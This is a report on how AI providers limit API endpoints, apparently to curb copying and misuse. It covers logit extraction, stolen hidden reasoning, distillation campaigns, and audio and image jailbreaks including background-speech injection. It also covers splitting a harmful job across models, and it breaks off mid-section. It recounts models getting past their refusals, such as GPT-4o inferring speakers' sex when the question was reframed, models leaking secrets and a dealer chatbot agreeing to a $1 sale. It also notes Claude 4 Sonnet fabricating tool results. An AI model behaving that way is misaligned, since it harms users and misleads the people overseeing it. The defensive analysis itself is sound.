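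Finlayson and colleagues doubted that the attack's inefficiency would protect providers for long. Once an attacker has mapped the space of a model's outputs, they need far fewer queries to recover each further set of logits, and they can publish the map for others to use. Removing logit bias entirely would have been a stronger defence, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its API was not vulnerable to the attack.

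Carlini and colleagues also suggested less restrictive defences. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of tokens the model must not use, which would prevent the attack and preserve some legitimate uses. It could add noise to the logits, though this would make them less useful. It could also pad the last layer with fake dimensions, as the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 dimensions wide.

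The 20 logprobs that OpenAI still returned also revealed the number format in which a model computes its logits, though this is a much smaller secret than a layer of the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the format from a single response in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one.

According to an article republished by O'Reilly in 2026, OpenAI returns no token log probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Google returns the top 20, and Anthropic has never returned any.

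### What auditors and developers lost

Finlayson and colleagues regarded the leak as a useful feature because outsiders could use it to check which model a company is serving. Each model's outputs occupy their own space, which serves as a signature. If the logits change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If both change, it has probably retrained the whole model. The same test could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence. In a trial on Pythia, the researchers could tell which of several successive training versions had produced an output.

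Finlayson and colleagues thought these benefits outweighed the harm, because knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor rebuild a model or improve its own. But auditors have to send the same queries as attackers, so the March 2024 changes made audits more expensive too. Both the harm and the benefits are somewhat speculative. Nobody had shown a damaging use of the stolen layer, and Finlayson and colleagues had demonstrated the signature test on open models but had not used it to catch a provider making an unannounced update.

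The loss to ordinary developers is more definite. A model that sorts support tickets into "urgent" and "routine" gives the same text answer whether it assigns "urgent" a probability of 99 percent or 51 percent. With logprobs, a developer can send the close cases to a person. Researchers also use logprobs to study calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80 percent confident is right about 80 percent of the time. Without them, a developer can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this costs more and gives a rougher estimate.

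The O'Reilly article argues that such signals are vital in fields like medicine and law, and that providers could offer them through a separate, more advanced endpoint. It also accepts the security argument for withholding them, since they help a rival copy the model.

### Prefilled answers

Some APIs have also let the caller write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping introductions, keeping a character consistent in role-play and producing a fixed format such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. For example, if the answer begins with a curly bracket, the model will probably continue with JSON.

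Prefilling also makes jailbreaks easier, much like the compliant opening words that Pelrine and colleagues added to their requests. The O'Reilly article cites a study in which prefill attacks worked very well against leading open-weight models. But it argues that a provider could screen prefilled text with a separate classifier, as many already do with prompts.

Anthropic ended support for prefilling in its Claude 4.6 models in February 2026. A request that contains a prefilled answer now returns an error, according to the *Model Migration Guide* for developers. The guide's summary lists replacements but gives no reason for the removal, so it may or may not have been intended as a security measure. Either way, it blocks jailbreaks that depend on prefilling.

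The main replacement, introduced in Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), is a mode that guarantees JSON in a format the developer chooses. Anthropic made it generally available on 4 February 2026. It is more reliable than starting the response with an opening bracket, but it doesn't support other old uses, such as beginning a story with a given sentence or keeping the good half of an answer and regenerating the rest.

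Later Claude models offer even fewer controls. A third-party guide, *Claude Opus 4.7*, reports that this model rejects temperature, top-p and top-k, which control how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might offer another way to infer logits. Removing these settings would prevent that, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

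### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first such model, on 12 September 2024, it decided to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model. The company hoped to check the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training.

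OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's full reasoning had disadvantages. Willison, who builds on these models as a developer, objected to it in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. When an answer is wrong, the full reasoning may show whether the model misunderstood the question or made a mistake halfway through, but a summary may omit the step where it went wrong. Outside auditors have the same problem and must rely on the provider's own monitoring.

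Anthropic showed full reasoning on earlier models but stopped on newer ones. Its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the API leaves out the reasoning text by default, and that the model may decline requests to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. Developers can't switch the reasoning off.

To let a model continue a long task, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form and the developer's program sends it back with the next request. In mid-2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues exploited this arrangement in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* to recover hidden reasoning from models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After reporting the attacks to the companies, they found that the attacks no longer worked.

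Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction the company introduced expressly to hinder copying. The API now checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning dropped instead. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most copying-related abuse from new accounts. On several of these models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. This also protects private information in transcripts that developers publish or leak.

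This check is enforced, whereas the model only tends to decline requests for its reasoning. The check also affects honest developers, because many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its older messages with a summary, and others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic has added new functions for some of these jobs, but existing programs may need rewriting. Developers can avoid the error by dropping the reasoning, but the model may then generate many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

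### Training a rival model on the answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. This doesn't reproduce the original's weights, but a rival who wants a capable product may not need them. Distillation requires only text, so it works even when every option described above has been removed from the endpoint. Laboratories also use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

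After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. Anthropic made more detailed accusations on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

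The campaigns targeted Claude's strengths, such as programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through their IP addresses, request data and other technical evidence, in some cases with confirmation from other companies.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused laboratories. Anthropic also supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and it cited the campaigns as an argument for them. Fortune (2026) reported the charges as allegations and asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's account is strong evidence that large-scale copying through an API is practical, but it doesn't establish how much the copying improved the rivals' models.

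This copying is hard to prevent by restricting individual requests. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any customer might send. It becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The reported totals average about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would probably also affect many paying customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts and has tightened its checks on some kinds of customer.

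Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less valuable to a rival, but the rival can recover part of that value. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and used the results to train a small open model. The small model solved 68.4 percent of the problems in a mathematics test when trained on the answers alone. The researchers then had another model reconstruct plausible reasoning from the answers and the summaries that OpenAI provides. Adding this reasoning to the training data raised the score to 76.0 percent. The experiment did not include the real hidden reasoning, so it doesn't show how much more a rival would gain from that.

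A rival can also ask for reasoning directly. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. This reasoning can be useful for training even if it differs from the hidden original. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such requests, but a teacher may ask for much the same thing to explain an answer to students.

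## Sending a voice model the transcript instead of the audio

A provider can also limit what a language model receives. Speech is a good test case because a recording carries much more than words, and software can remove most of that extra information before it reaches the model. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and the language model receives only the text, whereas an end-to-end model receives the audio itself.

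### What each design passes on

In an end-to-end model, an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers that the language model processes directly. Those numbers can preserve information that a transcript almost entirely drops, including intonation, pauses, laughter, background noise, the presence of other speakers, and features of a voice that hint at the speaker's age, sex, mood or identity.

Amazon's Alexa and ChatGPT's first voice mode were cascades. OpenAI switched to an end-to-end design with GPT-4o in 2024. Cascades are still common because a developer can put a speech recogniser in front of any text model, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes.

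He, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* that developers switched to these models without asking whether each product needed them. End-to-end designs first became standard for images, because a written description of a picture rarely has enough detail, and developers then extended them to sound. The Princeton team instead applies least privilege, under which an assistant that only carries out spoken commands should get the words but not the voice, while a pronunciation tutor can get the audio because it needs the sound.

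### What GPT-4o inferred from voices

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers or guess traits such as ethnicity. To test this, He and colleagues took 150 short clips of each of 12 public figures from videos newer than the model's training data. They discarded every clip that GPT-4o could attribute from the transcript alone. Given simple prompts, the model refused to identify the speaker in at most 16.1 percent of any one person's remaining clips. When it answered, its accuracy ranged from 11.5 percent for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100 percent for Donald Trump, and was below 50 percent for seven of the 12. The speakers' voices are all over the internet, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4o could identify a private caller.

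The researchers then had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promoting 65 percent of the male voices and 34.8 percent of the female ones. For a makeup salesperson, the figures were 45 and 26 percent. Other questions produced little or no bias. The model suggested carpentry over housekeeping to 75 percent of male and 70 percent of female voices, and when asked to assess a presentation, it judged all 43 voices confident.

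The construction result is 13 of 20 men and 8 of 23 women, so a few different answers would have closed much of the gap. The finding that the voice affected the decision at all is stronger, because the words were identical.

A later benchmark, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem outlasted GPT-4o. It asked models to choose between two equally qualified people. On English questions about competence, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral 69.3 percent of the time when the demographic difference was stated in writing, 53.2 percent when it was stated in speech, and 4.0 percent when only the voices differed. The prompt pushed models to pick someone, which exaggerates the bias. But offering a neutral option raised the average neutral rate across models in the voice-only test from 2.8 percent to only 14.3 percent.

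He and colleagues also tested emotion recognition, which the European Union's AI Act bans in workplaces and schools with narrow exceptions. They used 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice, and instructed GPT-4o to refuse such requests in a workplace setting. In one scenario, a user preparing a legal case asked it to detect a client's emotion and ignore any restrictions. GPT-4o refused the request for 43.1 percent of the audio clips and for all of the transcripts. Among the clips it answered, it recognised 84.6 percent of the happy ones and 48.3 percent of the angry ones, where guessing would get about half. In a second workplace scenario, it refused for 86.8 percent of the clips, so the refusal rate depended heavily on the wording.

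### Why the transcript is the firmer limit

GPT-4o's refusals are a learned restriction. The model refused for all 43 voices when He et al. asked directly whether a speaker was male or female, but it answered correctly 90.7 percent of the time when they presented the question as sorting rock climbers into divisions.

A cascade enforces the limit outside the model. If the recogniser transcribes all 43 recordings correctly, the language model receives the same sentence 43 times, and no prompt can recover the pitch of a voice from that text.

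Sending only the transcript hides the speaker's voice, but the words can still identify them. He and colleagues had to discard 119 of their 150 Trump clips because GPT-4o recognised Trump from the transcript. The speech recogniser also processes the recording, so the company has to protect that data even though the language model never receives it.

Accent can also affect the result through transcription errors. Wang and colleagues ran their synthetic clips through Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, and discarded any with more than 5 percent of words wrong. This removed 9.2 percent of the African English clips and 6.8 percent of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent for varieties of Chinese. A cascade used for job interviews would keep an applicant's accent from the language model, but the accent might still cause errors in the transcript of their answers.

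### What a cascade gives up

A transcript obviously loses the speaker's tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared cascades, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model, with four end-to-end models, which take the audio directly. On four tasks where the words suffice, the best cascade beat the three open models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored within about two points of that cascade on three of the tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, but led by 9.6 points on trivia questions. Gemini is built on a different language model from the cascade, so that lead may reflect wider knowledge rather than access to the audio. On sarcasm, Gemini scored 68.1 percent and the cascade 60.0 percent, but on recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, they scored 51.9 and 51.8 percent. Access to the audio therefore helped less than one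 might expect, at least in these older models. With loud background chatter, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, compared with 2.6 for the cascade.

A voice can also carry information that makes an answer safer. If a child asks how to use a power drill, a good assistant would tell them to find an adult, but a transcript doesn't show that the speaker is a child. End-to-end models often fail to use this information even when they have it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro recognised a child's voice 83.1 percent of the time when asked directly, but took it into account in only 39.5 percent of its answers. That share rose to 85.0 percent when the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was a child.

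One possible compromise is to have a separate program detect the one cue a product needs and add it to the transcript. The language model would then be told, for example, that the speaker is a child, without receiving the audio. The detector would still have to judge every caller's age, and its mistakes would end up in the model's input. He and colleagues propose a related approach, altering pitch and other identifying features before the audio reaches an end-to-end model. Researchers have studied such voice anonymisation, but no one had tested it with audio language models when He and colleagues wrote.

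Transcribing the audio first also adds delay. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) measured 405 to 625 milliseconds for cascades and 238 for an end-to-end system on one question-answering task. In a conversation, handoffs between the stages of a cascade can also lose the timing of pauses and interruptions. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-learning company Speak cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80 percent with an end-to-end model, compared with earlier turn-based systems. The figure comes from an early customer evaluation in a product announcement.

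Transcription errors matter most when the recogniser is poor. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) tested systems that find objects in satellite images from spoken descriptions. A cascade, which transcribes the speech and then works from the text, scored 53.0 percent with a weak recogniser. Its errors often occurred because the transcript had lost the words for the object's location. With a recogniser trained on that kind of description, the cascade scored 80.8 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for the best system that used the speech directly. The vocabulary was small and fixed, so ordinary conversation would be harder.

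Accessibility is a strong argument for offering voice. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) points out that an injured person may be unable to type. Accessibility is a weaker argument against cascades, because they also accept speech, except for people whose speech the recogniser handles badly.

He and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that training a model to refuse is simpler than building different systems for different uses, and can cover many other risks. The second is that singling out audio may seem arbitrary, because images also reveal sensitive facts, such as where someone took a photograph. They accept that robust training could solve the problem but reply that simple prompts defeated the training they tested. They also argue that audio is unusually easy to restrict, because software can separate the words from the voice, while a picture has no equivalent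 of a transcript.

### Splitting the conversation from the work

Developers can now use more than one design in the same product. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a cascade, a single end-to-end model, and GPT-Live, in which a voice model handles the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. It recommends the cascade for developers who want to inspect the text between stages, for example to run policy checks before the agent responds.

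With GPT-Live, developers can build the requests to the backend model themselves, using transcripts of the call. OpenAI warns that the transcripts may contain mistakes and advises developers to enforce permissions and confirmations in their own application. If a bank handled refunds this way, the backend model could decide each one from the transcript and the account records without receiving the caller's voice. The voice model would still receive the audio and might speak differently to different callers.

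According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the voice model cannot run code and lacks broad access to tools except through the models it delegates to. OpenAI cites this as one reason the voice model itself poses little cybersecurity risk.

### Jailbreaks through speech

A model that accepts audio or images gives a caller more ways to attempt a jailbreak. Whether these work better than text depends on the attack and the model.

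Plain harmful requests are little more likely to succeed when spoken than when typed. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech and found that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 99 percent of the text tests and 100 percent of the audio ones, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5 percent of harmful requests in English text and 92.1 percent in clear speech.

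Results for deliberate jailbreaks are less consistent. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared written and spoken versions of one kind of jailbreak. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 44.4 percent in text to 57.9 percent in audio on GPT-4o's voice API, but fell from 98.9 to 84.6 percent on the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. *StyleBreak* (2025) found audio much more effective than text on several open models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, jailbreaks weakened refusals more in text than in speech, partly because the models more often gave short refusals to spoken requests.

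Some attacks depend on the sound itself. Wang and colleagues placed a harmful instruction in the background of an innocent spoken request, as if a second person were talking. Depending on the model, 47 to 82 percent of the unsafe answers this produced were to instructions that the model handled safely when given alone. An outsider could also use this method to attack the caller, for instance through a video playing in the room. Sending the model a transcript instead of the audio would let a filter inspect any background speech that was transcribed, but it would not stop a jailbreak that works through its wording.

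Defences can reduce the risk without removing audio. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested ten open models and found that a defensive prompt cut the average success rate of attacks by 73.9 percent, to 6.4 percent. The prompt is a learned restriction, and it worked less well on some attacks than on others.

### Jailbreaks through images

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of hiding a harmful request in pictures and compared them with similar attacks in text. The visual version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and the text version in 12. An attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the table gives the highest success rate for each kind when several attempts were allowed.

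| Model | Best text attack | Best image attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Against these attacks, refusing images would have helped substantially only with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even that gap is uncertain, because the researchers report no result for one of the text attacks on that model. Against the other models, a caller limited to text could do about as well or better. But averages can hide large differences between the image and text versions of a single attack. One attack that encoded the request in symbols succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 40.9 percent of the time as an image and 10.7 percent as text.

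### Whether newer models have closed the gap

OpenAI's voice models have become safer. On recordings of real users asking about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safe responses, compared with 0.74 for the previous voice model. The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI picked cases that the older one handled badly. OpenAI published no scores for the same requests in text, so the results don't measure the gap between voice and text. OpenAI's testers also tried to make the model identify speakers, a failure that He and colleagues had found in GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that its safeguards held up in later rounds of testing but gave no success rates.

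The gap between text and speech remained wide for private data in Wang and colleagues' tests. They asked models to repeat, format or save messages containing secrets such as account numbers, and counted a leak whenever the model restated the secret. Gemini 3 Pro leaked the secret 23.9 percent of the time in text and 77.7 percent in clear speech. Gemini 3 Flash leaked 88.8 percent of the secrets in clear English speech, even though it correctly flagged 98.0 percent of such items as sensitive when asked. In a cascade, a filter could redact an account number from the transcript before the language model received it, if the recogniser had transcribed the number correctly.

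## Callers who attach their own tools to a text endpoint

A caller can build an agent around an endpoint that accepts and returns general text, even if the provider offers no tools. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions one after another and receives the results. A developer can remove a tool from an assistant by deleting the code that runs it, but here that code belongs to the caller, so the provider can't delete it.

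### A weather lookup in three steps

Suppose a caller wants a text-only endpoint to answer weather questions. The caller's program sends a question about the weather in Paris, with an instruction to write WEATHER and a city name whenever the answer needs a forecast.

1. The model writes "WEATHER Paris".
2. The caller's program recognises the format, asks an ordinary weather service about Paris and receives the figure of 25 degrees.
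3. The program sends a second request containing the question, the model's line and the figure, and the model writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

The endpoint received and returned text twice. The provider took no part in the second step, and the caller can change what the program does there without asking anyone. For a longer job, the program repeats the steps until the model writes a final answer.

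The pattern comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). They gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples that combined written reasoning with text commands to search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page and submit an answer. A program ran the commands and returned the results as text. PaLM scored 60.9 percent on a fact-checking test, compared with 56.3 percent when it reasoned without Wikipedia. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored slightly lower with Wikipedia than without, at 27.4 percent against 29.4. PaLM needed only the examples in its prompt to use the tools, with no change to its weights.

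The tool-calling features that providers now sell use the same pattern, with a set format for the calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that OpenAI inserts the function descriptions into the model's instructions, where they count as ordinary input tokens. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the vast majority of tool traffic involves functions that customers define and run themselves. If a provider switches this feature off, callers lose a convenient format but can still describe their functions in the prompt.

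### What a provider removes by withholding tools

Some tools run on the provider's machines. Anthropic, for example, hosts web search, page fetching and code execution, and a single request can trigger several searches. Without hosted tools, callers have to write and maintain their own, and run them from computers and network addresses they get elsewhere. This removes the risk that a caller uses the tools to launch an attack from the provider's servers, although the caller may still launch it from other machines.

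Withholding hosted tools makes monitoring harder, because a provider that runs a tool knows what the tool did. When the caller runs it, the provider receives only a description of the function and whatever result the caller's program sends back. A function described as a weather lookup could do something quite different.

Reliability is harder to judge. Anthropic has trained its models on the exact formats of some common tools and reports that the models call these tools more reliably than a customer's own equivalents. But *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) found that ten models chose the right tools more often when they wrote "yes" or "no" beside each tool's name than when they used built-in calls. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the test on 14 models. *MCPVerse* (2025) tested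 models on fuller tasks, in which they also had to supply the tools' inputs and use their results.

| Test | Model | Built-in tool calls | Tools described in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools, 2025 | Average of 10 | 69.1% | 87.5% |
| Choosing tools, 2026 repeat | Average of 14 | 47.4% | 62.3% |
| Choosing tools, 2026 repeat | GPT-5 | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Choosing tools, 2026 repeat | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 48.3% |
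| Full tasks, few tools | GPT-5 | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Full tasks, few tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 35.6% |
| Full tasks, over 220 tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.4% | 15.1% |

The averages make the text method look better than it is. In the repeat, two models' built-in calls failed almost every time, and Somma and colleagues scored those failures as zero. Both tests of tool choice also left out inputs, such as a city name, that an agent usually needs. Results for individual models are unstable too. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 12.2 points better with text in the first test and 33.7 points worse in the second, where its data were incomplete.

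The fuller tasks are closer to what an agent does. With few tools, most models did about as well with text as with built-in calls. Claude 4 Sonnet was the exception, because it often made up tool results instead of waiting for them. With more than 220 tools, most models did much worse with text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found a similar split for GPT-5 nano, which did better with text on simple tasks and with built-in calls on multi-turn tasks.

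MCPVerse tried the text method because some APIs limited the number of tools, in OpenAI's case to 128. Putting the descriptions of all the tools in the prompt got past the limit, but GPT-5 scored only 23.4 percent with the full set. An attacker who needs five tools would not have this problem.

### What misuse reports show about callers' own tools

Attackers have connected language models to their own tools since at least 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used its own framework to connect Claude to ordinary security-testing tools. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

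If Anthropic had withheld its hosted tools, the group would still have had the tools it ran itself. But the group also relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the case doesn't show how well it would have managed with only a text endpoint.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports this way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attackers had built their own frameworks, and others can now download similar ones.

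### Whether friction stops less skilled misusers

A provider might withhold tools anyway, arguing that most people who would misuse a model are not programmers and that a small obstacle will deter many of them. The reliability results give this some support, because errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent needs 20 tool calls in a row and each works 95 percent of the time, only 36 percent of runs finish without an error. If each call works 99 percent of the time, 82 percent do. An agent can retry a failed call, so fewer runs actually fail, but an unskilled operator may not know why a run has failed.

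However, callers can easily overcome this obstacle. OpenAI's published example of a complete tool-calling program is about 70 lines long, and a caller who can't write one can download a framework or ask a model to write the code. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a single activist attacked political parties and media organisations. The company concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers.

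These cases are weak evidence about how many people friction stops, because Anthropic selected the most notable operations and could not count people who gave up before doing anything worth reporting. A direct test would compare misuse of the same model with and without tools, and neither of Anthropic's reports does that. Friction probably deters some casual misusers, but the reports give a provider little reason to rely on it against anyone persistent. Friction also burdens honest developers, who have to write the same programs.

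### Splitting a job into harmless-looking requests

A caller who controls the program also decides how much of a job each request reveals. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this with pairs of models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A strong model did the part of a harmful job that was difficult but looked innocent by itself, and a weaker model that rarely refused did the easy, openly harmful part.

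On 300 harmful programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3 percent of the time alone. Claude, the stronger model, did only the harmless part of each task, and Llama did the harmful part. When Claude was given both parts, it refused the harmful one. Training Claude to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not have helped, because it contributed only harmless work.

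The size of the gain depended on the weaker model. Mistral 7B succeeded 24 percent of the time alone and 50 percent of the time with Claude's help. GPT-4 graded the results. All of these models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on their particular weaknesses, and success generally rose when either model was better.

The 2025 espionage campaign also relied on splitting up the work. Its framework gave Claude separate tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and the operators pretended to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so sustained. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that language models prompted to act as filters tend to miss a harmful job that a caller divides into harmless steps or spreads across several accounts.

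### Structured access

The limits that work better on these callers don't depend on who runs the tools. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the reasoning behind many of them. A trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who publishes the file can't take it back, but one who keeps it on a server can set conditions on the model's use and change them later.

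Shevlane divided the conditions into two groups. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around use controls by altering the model or copying it, for instance through its outputs. Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedure for getting access. To prevent a model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Other procedural controls include quotas, monitoring, different tiers of access and the power to revoke access.

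Shevlane accepted the concern that this gives AI companies a great deal of power over who may use a model, and proposed that governments or independent bodies set standards for these decisions. He also doubted that publishing models would spread power evenly, since people who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most from them.

### Identity checks and tiered access

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a current version of these controls. Automated systems monitor the use of models that OpenAI considers especially capable at hacking, and the company may temporarily cut off access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. Developers have a strong reason to attach an identifier to each of their users, since OpenAI may otherwise suspend the whole organisation because of one person.

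Customers doing legitimate security work can apply to OpenAI for Trusted Access. Approval covers a particular person or service, project and model, and the more specialised tier requires separate approval. OpenAI says approval doesn't configure the customer's tools. It advises customers to check each proposed tool call against what they have authorised, and to block the call if the check is unavailable.

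Identity checks fail when an attacker uses someone else's account. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer, and mixed the traffic with the key owners' own. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI requires customers to list the network addresses they will use. If OpenAI rejects requests from other addresses, a thief would need access to the customer's network as well as the key.

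### Classifiers and weaker models

A provider can also have a less capable model answer some requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that small AI systems called classifiers examine requests and outputs, and that when one detects a restricted biology task, Opus 5 answers instead of the more capable Fable 5. Requests for offensive hacking techniques also go to an Opus model. The caller's agent keeps all its tools, but a weaker model directs them.

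The switch is enforced, but a trained classifier decides when to make it and can be wrong. Anthropic warns users to expect frequent switches even in routine security work, and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. On the Opus 5 models, the classifiers also check files, web results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. This gives them a chance to inspect the results a caller's tools return, but a document the user didn't write can also trigger a switch.

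Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models during the period covered by its 2026 report, although it found plenty with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This is consistent with the safeguards having worked, but the newer models were available for only part of that period, and Anthropic could report only what it detected.

Callers can at least see these switches. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable less effective, without telling the user, at some requests about developing advanced language models. It apologised in June 2026 after an outcry and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. With a hidden limit, an honest developer can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

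### Instructions and output formats held on the server

A narrower endpoint can prevent the caller from setting the instructions. Shevlane described an application that puts each user's question into a fixed template. The template contains sample mathematics questions with their answers, and a question about an American presidential election with a refusal. The user can't change the template but can still type an instruction such as the WEATHER one as part of the question. Whether the model follows it depends on learned restriction, as with other single-task features that rely on instructions.

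A fixed output format is a firmer limit. If code on the server returns only one of five categories for a support ticket and rejects anything else, the model can't send back a search term or a command. But the provider also has to control the question. In the test by Johnson and colleagues, "yes" and "no" were enough to choose among tools because the researchers had written the list of tools. A caller who can ask a model any yes-or-no question can use the answers to direct an agent, though it would take many more requests.

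## Limiting a model to one task by instruction, by training and inside the network

A developer who wants a general model to do one job usually says so in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Researchers have also tried training a separate model on that job alone, and limiting the calculations a model can perform while it answers.

### The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot

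In December 2023, the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a chatbot for customers' questions, apparently built by Fullpath, a software company that had adapted ChatGPT for car dealers. Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars, noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT" in the chat window. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, he wanted to see how general the bot was, so he asked it for something unrelated to cars. Screenshots soon spread showing the bot writing Python code to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and recommending a Ford truck. Another visitor, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, which the bot called "a legally binding offer", according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*.

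The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* could not confirm the screenshots because the dealership had taken the bot down. About a day after the reports began, the magazine tried what seemed to be the same product at other dealerships, and those bots refused every question unrelated to cars. According to Gizmodo, Fullpath's chief executive said that people had spent hours trying to manipulate the bot, that it had resisted many of their attempts, and that it never disclosed confidential dealership data.

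The attackers were the callers themselves, and they gained little beyond free use of a model that the public could already use through ChatGPT. The $1 offer was only text in a chat. The refusals a day later suggest that Fullpath could tighten the limit quickly, but journalists asked too few questions to show how well the new limit would have held.

### How often instructed chatbots stray

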